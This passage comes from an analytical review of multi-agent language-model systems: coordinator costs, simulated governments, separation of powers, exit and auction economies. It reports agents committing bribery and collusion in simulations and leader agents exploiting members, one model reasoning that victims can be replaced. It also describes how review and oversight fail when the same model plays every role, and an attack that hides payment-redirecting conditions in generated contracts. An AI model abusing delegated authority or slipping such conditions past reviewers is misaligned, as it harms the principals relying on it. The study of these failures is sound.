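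Simple experiments could separate these causes. The researchers could run the Tang team with a reviewer that approves everything, remove the monitor from the Edo team, or give all the agents neutral prompts while keeping the stages the same. Running each version several times would show which differences are larger than chance would produce.

### The models and the governments

Fei and colleagues treat the governments as templates that history has already tested, not as literal equivalents of agent teams. But they also claim that the structure of each team "preserves historical fidelity". The resemblance is looser than that suggests, and the paper cites no history of any of the seven governments.

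In the US model, a rejection ends the task, but a real president who vetoes a bill returns it to Congress with objections. Congress can then revise the bill or override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In this respect, the real US system is closer to the Tang model. Athenian citizens voted in an assembly of thousands and filled most offices by lot, and the agent version has neither feature. In Edo Japan, the shoguns required the lords to spend alternate years in the capital and kept their families there, largely to prevent revolts. The agents in the Edo team have no reason to revolt, so their local autonomy doesn't carry that risk.

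The same is true of all seven teams. Their members are copies of one model with one task, while the people in these governments had families, rivals and ambitions. The scores therefore don't measure how well a government restrained its officials or settled conflicts of interest. They also don't show which governments were better administrators, since with Kimi the Soviet team had the lowest score of all on one benchmark and the highest on the other.

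The argument that history has tested these designs is also weaker than it looks. The Tang dynasty lasted almost three centuries, but its armies, harvests and tax revenues contributed to that, not just its review procedure. A procedure can help a dynasty stay in power without being good at catching mistakes in a plan.

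## When a coordinator is worth its cost

A coordinator tends to help when a task splits into parts that agents can do separately, and to hurt when each step depends on the last. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 80.8% more often than a single agent. On a planning game, they succeeded 50.3% less often than a single agent, and teams whose members never communicated did worst, succeeding 70.0% less often. Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change from adding agents was −0.3%.

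### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each model the same tools and task prompts in five structures:

- A single agent worked alone, for at most ten steps.
- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the software joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator directed three agents for up to five rounds.
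- In a decentralised team, three agents discussed the task for three rounds and tried to agree.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its workers could also message one another.

The expanded 2026 version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, structure and benchmark. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much each team's rate differed from it in relative terms.

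| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | Centralised, +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
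| Planning game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

In the planning game, agents craft objects in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the inventory. The first two jobs were therefore pointless, and the messages about them used up the budget.

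For a question about a company merger, by contrast, one agent can read the news while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies the merger's effect on operations. The single agent had to do these searches one after another and often stopped before it had looked widely enough.

The step limits may partly explain that last result. Kim and colleagues say they matched computation across structures, but the single agent could take ten steps, the three debaters 27 in total, and the coordinator's workers up to 45. They also report that all structures used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, and that the single agent had three times as many successes per token as the centralised team. The two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so those statements conflict unless they count different tokens. A single agent with 45 steps might have closed part of the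 gap on financial analysis.

### Putting a price on coordination

The centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Suppose a single-agent run costs 10 cents and the cost is proportional to the number of turns. A team run then costs about 38 cents. On financial analysis, a hundred team runs cost an extra $28 and produce 28 more correct answers, or about a dollar for each, which a consultancy would gladly pay. On web research, a gain of 0.2% means one more correct answer in well over a thousand runs, at a cost of several hundred dollars.

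Larger teams need even more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their data, and it rises from about 24 turns with three agents to 69 with six, so turns grow faster than the number of agents. However, they fitted the curve to very few team sizes, and in a separate test one Gemini model did best with seven agents.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this capability saturation. When the single agent is already good, a team has less room to improve on it but needs just as much coordination.

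The 45% threshold comes from a regression, an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the task and the team. Leaving aside smaller terms, the benefit of more agents is 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero when *b* is 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could lie between 0.3 standard deviations below the average and 0.7 above it, even if the 0.236 is exactly right.

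The evidence for the threshold also weakens under a stricter test. Configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, and when Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value for the key coefficient rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still describe saturation as their most robust finding because the single agent's score passed the stricter test. But that result shows only that teams do well on the tasks a single agent does well on.

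The results for individual models are more persuasive. Eight models each attempted 20 software tasks and 20 command-line tasks, which gives 16 comparisons between a single agent and four teams. In seven of these the single agent scored 45% or more, and in six of the seven it beat all four teams, which would rarely happen by chance. In the other nine, the best team always beat the single agent, but this is weaker evidence because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a fifth by luck. The largest gain was for GPT-5 nano, a small model, which fixed 5% of the software problems alone and 35% with a coordinator. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 70% alone to 50% with a coordinator.

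Even so, 45% is a rough guide at best. On office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9%, and a decentralised team still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored only 34.4%, and adding a coordinator made the results worse.

### How well the equation predicts

The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out when fitting it. Most of that is unrelated to coordination, since a simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360.

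Yet the full equation picked the best structure for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. These two results are compatible because choosing a structure requires only the right ranking. If the equation predicts 40% for one team and 50% for another, and they actually score 20% and 30%, it still picks the better team despite overestimating both scores by 20 points.

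The 87% figure applies to new combinations of models and benchmarks that were already used to fit the equation. Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on web research with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash). Each time, it selected the hybrid team, which scored 6 to 9 points below the best team. A developer with a new model would do better to run a small trial of two or three structures than to rely on the equation.

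### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that the teams give 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong answers.

The study measures wrong answers separately with the task-level ratio, which is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails on 40% of tasks and a team fails on 50%, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible in this example, because the team would have to fail on 688% of its tasks. Kim and colleagues put the actual ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their results give 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

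The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The paper gives no formula for them. The figure for independent teams is puzzling because these agents never exchange messages, and the study itself found no coordination failures among them when it classified errors. The trace-level measure also had no detectable effect on success once the regression accounted for the other measures.

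The classification of errors is better evidence that a coordinator catches mistakes. One common error was forgetting a fact the agent had established earlier. This occurred in 15.8% to 25.2% of baseline cases and 24.1% of cases with independent teams. Discussion among the agents reduced the rate to 11.2%, and a coordinator reduced it to 8.3%.

### Averaging instead of coordinating

Kim and colleagues' independent teams were at a disadvantage because nothing compared their members' answers. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 independently estimate the probability of an event, and software averaged their estimates. In another structure, a coordinator split the question among three specialists.

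The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All resolved after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

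The plain average scored 0.159 and cost 10 cents per question, while the coordinator's team scored 0.162 and cost 31 cents. The coordinator therefore delivered practically the same accuracy at about three times the cost. However, the test put coordinators at a disadvantage because the specialists had no web search and so had few separate sources to investigate. Kim and colleagues' coordinators had been useful for that kind of investigation. The study also has no single-agent baseline, and none of the differences in accuracy between its five structures was statistically significant.

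### A fixed order and self-chosen roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested whether agents could divide up work and share information without a coordinator. In the "sequential" structure, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each agent reads the finished work of all those before it, then chooses its own role or contributes nothing.

Dochkina compared this with a structure in which a coordinator assigns every role at the start and the agents then work in parallel. In a third structure, which she calls fully autonomous, all the agents choose their roles at the same time and can see only which roles they took in earlier tasks.

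The sequential teams scored 14% higher than the coordinator's teams and 44% higher than the autonomous ones, but these figures come from different experiments. The 14% is from teams of 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, and two other models showed gains of about 12%. This comparison used 120 tasks per model. The 44% is from a pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model. Dochkina reports more than 25,000 runs in total, although the three series she lists add up to about 20,810, and most of the runs tested other things.

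A language model gave each solution one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and how easily someone could act on it. The sequential Claude teams averaged 14.0 points out of 16 and the coordinator's teams 12.3. No person checked the scores, and Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour longer answers. The sequential structure could well produce longer answers, because each agent adds to the finished work of the agents before it.

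Self-chosen roles probably don't explain the result either. In a separate test, Dochkina let agents choose their roles or gave them fixed ones. Free choice raised Claude's score by 3.5% but lowered that of another model, GLM-5, by 9.6%. Yet GLM-5 had done 12.2% better in the sequential structure than under a coordinator. The more likely cause is that agents in the sequential structure could read one another's finished work, which the coordinator's workers could not.

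Other studies offer some support for this explanation. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's test, the most accurate forecasts came from a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster working in sequence, although their roles were fixed and their lead could be due to chance. Pipelines also gave the most consistent gains of the seven governments that Fei and colleagues compared.

Working in sequence is slow. If each contribution takes a minute, 16 agents in sequence need 16 minutes, while a coordinator and 15 parallel workers need about two. The later agents also have more to read. Dochkina suggests a compromise in which agents work in parallel within small groups, and each group reads what the earlier groups produced.

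### Why the two studies disagree

Kim and colleagues found almost no overall difference between teams with a coordinator and teams that decided by discussion, while Dochkina found that coordinators did clearly worse than agents working in a fixed order. The different tasks explain part of the difference in results. Dochkina's agents wrote plans for invented business problems, such as moving a company to a new security system. An extra contributor can make a plan more complete and seldom ruins it. In the planning game, an unnecessary step uses up the budget, and the team succeeds only if the object exists at the end.

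The coordinators also had different jobs. In Kim and colleagues' study, the coordinator checked the workers' results and could send the team back for another round. Dochkina's coordinator wrote one plan and took no further part in the work, so it could not catch mistakes or fill gaps. Her result is evidence against planning everything in advance, but not against an agent that reviews and combines the work.

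Neither study tested the other's structure on its own tasks, so their results don't show how much each difference matters. Dochkina also did not test whether a single agent, revising its own plan, could match the team of 16.

### Can a stronger model replace the structure?

If capability saturation is real, better models should make teams less useful, because a single agent will pass the threshold on more tasks. Results from the three newer models in Kim and colleagues' study complicate this prediction. All three scored the same on a general index of ability, higher than any of the original nine. On web research, the best team still beat a single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Working alone, the two Gemini models succeeded on only about a third of the tasks. A model's record on a particular task is therefore a better guide to whether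 a team will help than its general ability is.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) directly tested whether a buyer should pay for a better model or for better rules. The rules govern which agent sees which information, which reports count as evidence and how the group keeps its shared record. The experiments had two safeguards that most comparisons of teams lack.

Han compared small models that followed a rule with a matched baseline, a much larger model that had no rule but made the same number of calls. Han also ran a control in which the agents went through the same procedure without the information that was supposed to make it work. If a valid rule raised accuracy from 30% to 80% and a version without that information raised it to 45%, the rule itself would account for 35 of the 50 points, and the extra steps for the other 15.

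In one experiment, agents had to identify the right answer among 12 using 16 clue cards, none of which was enough alone. A coordination rule divided all the cards among four workers, checked each worker's report against the card and put the valid reports in a shared table. With this rule, Llama models with 8 billion parameters solved every case, beating a 70-billion-parameter model without the rule by 58 percentage points. The benefit came from covering all the clues, since accuracy fell to 26% when the rule gave three workers only two cards each and the procedure was otherwise the same.

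In another experiment, several agents repeated the same wrong clue, so a vote would only have confirmed the mistake. Checking each report against the original record put the small models 68 points ahead of the large one. Fines also depended on checking. In a simulation with agents that had a reason to lie, auditing a tenth of their reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, but when the auditor could not tell false reports from true ones, no level of fine had any effect.

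Stronger models made some of these rules unnecessary. Han tested three models on three tasks, including one that involved tracking a situation as newer records overrode older ones. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from valid rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with valid rules than with broken ones on any of the tasks, apparently because it could work out which records to trust by reading them. Each comparison used only ten cases, so the order of the models is less certain than that they differed.

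Software can also replace a rule. On questions that require several documents, a hand-written rule for following links between them found 13.5 points more of the relevant passages than a keyword search, and a trained ranking model added another 7 points. The final answers did not clearly improve, though. Their estimated gain over keyword search was 7.9 points, with an interval from −14.3 to 30.2.

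Most of Han's tasks were artificial, and equal numbers of calls don't cost the same, since a call to a 70-billion-parameter model is more expensive than a call to a small one. Han also didn't give the strongest models the clue-card task. They would probably solve it easily with all 16 cards, and a developer who owns all the information can give it to one good model. The developer can't do that when the cards belong to different principals. The energy consultancy and the data company would still need rules for what their agents share and whose reports count, however capable the agents were.

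## Agents that hold authority: corruption, separated powers and exit

The agents in the experiments so far had little to gain from misusing their power. A planner, for example, gained nothing by overruling a reviewer. But an agent that controls a shared budget, or takes a cut from the agents under it, may gain a great deal. Other agents can watch it, software can block what the rules forbid, and the agents under it can leave. The evidence that these restraints work is still weak. Courts and auditors did not prevent corruption in simulated governments. A system that turns rules into code was published with results from only a tiny pilot. And in a game where exploited agents always left their leader, leaders kept exploiting them.

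### Three simulated governments

In March 2026 a group of researchers published simulations in which language models held government offices under three regimes:

- The "US federal" regime had 28 agents, including a president, 15 cabinet departments, both houses of Congress, an audit office and the courts.
- The "communist" regime had 21. A General Secretary and a Politburo held most of the power, and a planning authority directed production.
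- The "socialist" regime had 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council, in an economy that was partly public and partly private.

The researchers stress that these are labels for scenarios and not claims about real countries.

A standard run lasted 40 steps. At each step a "game master" chose which office acted next and decided the result of its action. The software let agents send each other private messages and transfer money, and these ordinary powers created the temptation to act corruptly. A ministry could, for instance, steer a contract to another agency and agree in private on what it would be paid for doing so.

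The study tested six models, with a single model filling all the offices in each run. The main results cover 180 runs, 8 to 12 for each combination of model and regime.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts one segment at a time. It gave each segment up to five points on each of four criteria: abuse of entrusted power (weighted 30%), private benefit (25%), concealment (25%) and harm to institutions (20%). A segment counted as corrupt if its weighted average was at least 3 and the judge's confidence was at least 70 out of 100.

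A run counted as corrupt if any segment of it was corrupt. The table gives the share of runs with "core" corruption, which includes bribery, theft, fraud and favouritism but excludes broader failures such as selective enforcement.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
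| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

### Does the regime matter more than the model?

Across the whole table, the choice of model affects corruption more than governance structure does, although the researchers conclude the opposite. The average over the six models ranges from 57% under the socialist regime to 74% under the communist one. The average over the three regimes ranges from 23% for Claude to 100% for Qwen 4B.

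The claim applies only to models "below saturation", which excludes those that break the rules almost every time. With just Claude and GPT-5 mini, the regime averages range from 15% to 51%, while the two models average 23% and 49%. The regime does matter more than the model here, but only because the comparison leaves out the worst-behaved models, which account for most of the difference between models. A safer reading is that institutions can make a difference once a model behaves reasonably well, but that none of these three could correct a model that didn't.

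Even then, how well a regime does depends on the model. Claude was corrupt in six of ten runs under the US federal regime and one of ten under the communist regime, while GPT-5 mini did worse under the communist regime than the federal one. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 60% is 26% to 88%. Only the socialist regime did best with both models, and the reason is unclear because the regimes differ in their offices, economies and number of agents as well as in how they divide power. The regimes' names may also matter. A model playing a Politburo may write about corruption because the two appear together in books it was trained on.

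The judge may also have counted corruption that no agent committed. Its instructions describe smugglers bribing transport officers to divert fuel as a clear case of corruption. In a simulation where the game master narrates events, such a bribe could appear in the story without any agent having offered or taken one.

At least three people checked each of 200 segments. By their majority verdict, 82% of the segments the judge flagged were corrupt, and the judge missed 26% of the corrupt ones. The researchers infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low. That is reasonable for segments but doesn't follow for runs. The judge read 28,112 segments, roughly 150 per run, so it had many chances to catch a corrupt run, and one false alarm was enough to count a clean run as corrupt.

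The researchers also report that light safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures. One of these safeguards was a short charter that banned bribes and collusion and told agents to disclose conflicts of interest. This finding is hard to weigh because one appendix table lists the charter as a setting they ran and another lists it as not run.

### When a second agent is a second check

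The US federal regime had the most elaborate oversight, but Claude still did worst there, possibly because the same model played the officials, the auditors and the judges. A model that doesn't recognise a favour as a conflict of interest when it plays a minister probably won't recognise it when it plays a judge.

A more basic problem is that an agent with the title of reviewer may have no power to stop anything. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test this. It lists 599 actions a coding agent might take, such as deleting a file outside its workspace or reading a file of passwords, and identifies the smallest sets of participants (people, agents or reviewing models) that could bring each one about. If one agent can take an action alone, no other participant is a check on it, even one formally assigned to review it.

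They applied the method to 13 settings of three coding tools. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which the agent must ask for approval and one called Full Access. Switching to Full Access barely lengthened the list of possible acts, from 597 to all 599. The main difference was that the agent could do everything alone, including the 279 acts that also needed a reviewer's agreement in the approval mode.

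In OpenCode, another coding tool, a restriction had no effect on this measure. Its planning mode stops the main agent from editing files in the normal way, but the agent can still edit them by running commands or by delegating to another agent. The planning mode and the ordinary building mode allowed the same 537 acts, and in both modes a single agent could do each of them.

Chen and colleagues describe two effects of adding an agent. If three agents all know the password to the consultancy's account, any of them can spend the money, so the third only adds another way to lose it. They call this replication. If one agent must request a payment and another must approve it, the payment needs both agents. They call this separation. They measure the difference by giving a participant one point for an act it can perform alone, half a point if it needs one other participant, a third if it needs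 two, and so on, then averaging the points over all 599 acts. The Codex agent scores 0.76 with approvals, or (318 + 279/2)/599, and 1.00 with Full Access. When it creates helpers, each gets the same score as the agent, and the agent's own score doesn't fall.

This measure counts how many participants must agree but doesn't assess how well they judge. The agent scores 0.76 both in a Codex mode where the reviewer is a person and in one where it is a language model. The score is therefore the same whether or not the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots.

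### AgentCity, where agents vote and code executes

AgentCity, a design from April 2026, relies less on watchers than on software that makes abuses impossible. It is meant for agents with different owners that work together over the open internet, where no owner can see the whole process. Agents make the rules, software carries them out and people judge what went wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which presents an earlier form of the design, takes this separation of powers directly from Montesquieu, Locke and the framers of the US Constitution.

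The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) and run automatically when their conditions are met. People write the contracts that define who may take part and how voting, work and judging proceed, and the agents cannot change these. The agents only decide how to divide particular jobs into tasks, with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard for each. AgentCity calls this legislation, but it is closer to a project plan than to a law.

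Suppose an agent proposes a public table of electricity prices for 1,000 dollars, 600 to collect the figures and 400 to check them. Once the proposal has the five sponsors it needs, an official agent called the Regulator publishes data on past performance. The agents then take a straw poll and discuss the plan for up to three rounds. Finally, each agent ranks all the competing plans. The vote is valid if 60% of agents take part, and the plan that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is approved.

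Software then checks the winning plan against the contracts that people wrote. If the plan's tasks add up to 1,100 dollars, it cannot take effect. This check is regimentation, like the spending cap in the electricity report. If the plan passes, another official agent, the Codifier, copies its terms into a standard contract, and software checks that every term matches.

Agents then bid for the two tasks. The score for each bid is:

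0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

Reputation and skill match both run from 0 to 1. For the checking job, an agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a perfect match that asks for 300 dollars scores 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so even with a perfect match and a price of 100 dollars it scores only 0.60, and it would have to ask for less than 60 dollars to win. The formula shields established agents from competition as well as protecting the buyer from unknown bidders.

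Suppose the established agent wins and reports checks it never did. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that it cannot rewrite the log later without being detected. Software compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if it differs too much. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the software compares their results.

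A panel of at least five people reviews the evidence. The panel can suspend the agent, lower its reputation or take money from the deposit that secures its good conduct. The agent's owner bears the loss, because an agent has no money or legal standing of its own. Like any fine, the penalty deters faked work only if the system catches it often enough.

### What AgentCity has shown so far

AgentCity reports results only from pilots with five agents, which used mock contracts instead of a blockchain. The pilots showed that the test game creates a conflict between individual and common interests and that different sets of rules lead to measurably different results. The main experiment was still in progress at publication. It puts 200 agents in an economy with a shared pool of resources for 200 rounds and compares four levels of governance, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs of each.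 A further experiment uses up to 1,000 agents.

The designers published 23 predictions for the main experiment in advance, along with the results that would refute them. For example, they expect the full system to complete more than 80% of its project milestones and a society without rules to complete fewer than 40%. If the society without rules completes more than 60%, they will accept that governance was not needed.

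The experiment leaves out two of the hardest problems. It replaces the human panel with fixed decision rules, so it doesn't test what happens when panel members get tired, take bribes or disagree. It also assumes that the official agents, including the Regulator and the Codifier, are trustworthy. Even a complete success would therefore provide little evidence about how to restrain agents in office. The finances also need work, since the designers' own projection is that the system would collect 51,000 dollars a month and pay out 98,700.

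### Cases the code does not foresee

A smart contract carries out its terms exactly as written, which is a weakness when the terms are incomplete. The contract for the price table might release the money when a file arrives with figures for four countries. If the terms don't mention tax, a table that mixes prices with and without tax meets them, and the agent gets paid. A court could ask what the parties meant. AgentCity's panel could too, but only if somebody notices the error and brings it to them. If people had to interpret every contract, the system would lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

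The translation from plan to contract is another weak point. AgentCity's designers consider an attacker who controls both the Codifier and the program that turns its output into code, and who adds a hidden condition, such as one that redirects a payment when a certain number appears. The system's automatic checks, which examine the contract's structure, would miss it. The designers guess that human reviewers would find 30% to 50% of such conditions, so at least half would go undetected. They consider that unacceptable for critical infrastructure.

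The software compares the answers of several agents that repeat a task, but here too, their agreement means little if they all run on the same model, because they may share its faults. The designers therefore recommend models from several companies. They also concede that the system has no defence if most of the working agents are hostile and the human panel is corrupt.

### How large a group can hold its leader to account

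Exit is an agent's ability to leave a group or withdraw the authority it has delegated. It requires neither a panel nor a contract that covers every situation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, which means complaining from within the group. In theory, a leader that depends on its members will treat them well to keep them.

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, worked out when this threat is strong enough. In their model, agents can work alone or join a group whose leader makes decisions for them. The model has seven variables:

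- *m* is the size of the group, including the leader.
- κ is the fixed cost of running a group for one round, which its members share equally.
- ℓ is what an ordinary member loses each round by giving up control.
- *d* is what the leader takes from a member by exploiting it for one round.
- *L* is the number of rounds that members must stay before they can leave.
- δ is the probability that the game continues after each round.
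- α is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves when it can.

An agent on its own pays κ per round. In a group it pays κ/*m* + ℓ. Joining an honest group is therefore worthwhile if

*m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ),

with a minimum of two members. If ℓ is as large as κ, no group is worth joining.

The upper limit comes from what the leader loses when a member leaves. Its share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). In a group of three, that is a sixth of the total cost. In a group of 30, it is less than an eight-hundredth, so the leader hardly notices. Weighing this loss against the gain from exploitation, the leader does better to behave if

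*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (*d*(1 − δᴸ)).

The simulations use κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, with α = 1, so that every exploited member leaves. The lower limit on group size is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. For the upper limit, δᴸ is 0.951, so *m*(*m* − 1) can be at most 0.951/(0.4 × 0.049), or about 48.5. It is 42 for seven members and 56 for eight, so the largest group that can hold its leader to account has seven.

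The leader's expected gains and losses explain why the limit falls there. Exploiting one member until it can leave brings the leader an expected 1.96. The higher costs afterwards come to 2.26 in a group of seven, which is more than the leader gains, but only 1.70 in a group of eight, which leaves the leader better off.

If all 30 agents in a society belong to groups of three to seven, there must be five to ten groups. Such a society is polycentric, meaning it has several independent centres of authority. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas with many overlapping local governments. Here, the limit on group size makes the society polycentric. A single large group would take few resources to run, but its leader would have no reason to behave well.

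The upper limit on group size depends on how easily members can leave. It rises from 7 to 16 if they can leave after every round, but falls to 3 if they must stay for 20 rounds, and to 4 if only a quarter of exploited members leave. If the game is also likely to end soon, there may be no size at which a group is both worth joining and safe. For example, with δ = 0.9 and a five-round commitment, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining but can have at most two if the leader is to stay honest.

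### What groups of 30 agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game ten times with 30 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models in the study. Everyone began under one leader in five runs and free in the other five. Each run had 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, exploited members had to leave, and agents could change groups or offer to lead one.

Several groups emerged in every run. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members. Agents joined large groups to share the cost, but leaders exploited the members, and the groups broke up and formed again.

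After the first period, members were exploited in 53% of the rounds they spent in a group if the run began with a single leader, and in 42% if the agents began free. In runs where the agents began free, leaders kept 92% of what the groups saved compared with working alone. In runs that began with a single leader, leaders took 104%, which left the other members slightly worse off than if they had never joined.

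Luna leaders began exploiting additional members in 28% of their decisions in larger groups, consistent with the theory's prediction that larger groups are more dangerous. But they also did so in 21% of their decisions in groups of three to seven, where the theory predicted that exploitation would not benefit them.

These figures show that exit did little in this game to restrain an agent that already had selfish goals. They do not show that Luna is inclined to abuse power, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and described exploitation neutrally as "alternative treatment".

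### Why leaving was not much of a threat

The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations leaders could recruit new members, and agents that had left could often return. If a leader with seven members fills the empty place after one five-round period, its expected loss falls from 2.26 to about 0.11, while the gain from exploitation is still 1.96. On these assumptions, even a leader of three profits from exploitation, so members are at risk in every group worth joining.

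A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, seems to have relied on this. The researchers showed it the same situations that Luna leaders had faced and asked what it would do. Both models almost always volunteered to lead when they could (97% for Luna and 99% for Sol), but Sol began new exploitation in 42% of 1,988 decisions and Luna in 32%. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations were mostly about members who would soon be replaced, while Luna's were mostly about higher future costs.

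A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, and Sol never led a society of its own. The models also differed much less in the runs that began with a single leader (39% and 36%). Still, if more capable models are better at noticing that members can be replaced, exit will restrain them less.

The benefit of exit also depends on whether an agent has another group to join. In the simulated setting, an exploited member of a group of seven pays 1.14 per round. Moving to an honest group of the same size lowers this to 0.74, a saving of 0.40. If no other group exists, the member must work alone for 1.00 and saves only 0.14. If the only group had 30 members, leaving it would save just 0.03, so even a small cost of moving could keep an exploited member there. The simulations could not show this effect, because exploited members had no choice about leaving. Outside a game, an agent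 that leaves might lose its deposit, its reputation or access to data that only one company sells.

Having several rival groups doesn't solve the problem if their leaders all behave alike. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of centres from how differently they behave, and cite other research in which different language models gave strikingly similar answers to open questions. They did not test whether leaders that run on the same model make the same choices. If such leaders do, a member that leaves one can expect similar treatment from the next.

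Members in the game also had no way to warn each other. Each knew only how its own leaders had treated it, so a leader could exploit one group of members and then recruit replacements that had never dealt with it. A public record of exploitation would make replacements harder to find and bring the game closer to the formula's assumption. The researchers suggest that reputation, audits and legal penalties could hold leaders of larger groups to account, but they did not simulate any of these.

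## An economy of agents run by auctions

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a society in which agents buy each turn at an auction and pay the agent that acted before them. It uses virtual money and puts into practice the kind of economy that Zhuge and colleagues only sketched in 2023. The society's best results beat the comparison systems on all five kinds of task, but its averages are less impressive, and on mathematics its average is below a single agent's score. The auctions seem to matter less than the steady replacement of agents that lose money.

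### How an agent buys a turn

All the agents in a society run on the same model, and only their prompts differ. Each has a wake-up prompt (when to offer to act), an action prompt (what to do), a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. On every task, the program repeats this loop:

1. Each agent looks at the current state of the work and decides, yes or no, whether its wake-up condition applies.
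2. Among the agents that answered yes, the one with the highest bid wins. The program breaks ties at random.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner on a task has nobody to pay, so its money goes to the "house".
4. The winner acts, for example by searching a database or writing the next step of a calculation.

The loop ends when the task is finished, no agent wakes up, or the program reaches its step limit. The last agent to act collects the reward.

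Agents also pay rent at regular intervals, so an agent slowly runs out of money if it never acts. The program replaces each bankrupt agent with either a modified copy of the richest agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or a corrected version of an agent that failed, which they call exploration. The first time a newcomer wakes up, the program sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid, so it wins at least one turn. Its bid never changes after that.

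These rules come from older work. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and that no planner can collect it. Prices let people coordinate anyway, because a price carries information about what others know and want. John Holland designed the bucket brigade for a program of simple if-then rules, which bid for the right to post a message.

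Schmidhuber's neural version used the strength of a network's connections as money and kept the total constant, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. In the 1990s Eric Baum added property rights in a program he named the Hayek machine, where the owner of the right to act sold it to the highest bidder. It also removed agents that went broke and introduced new ones, as *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Qi and colleagues kept most of this design but replaced the hand-written rules with prompted language models.

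### One task, step by step

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a verifier 4, and each is active only when its own kind of work is due. A correct answer earns 10. The payments before rent are as follows.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain if the answer is right | Gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
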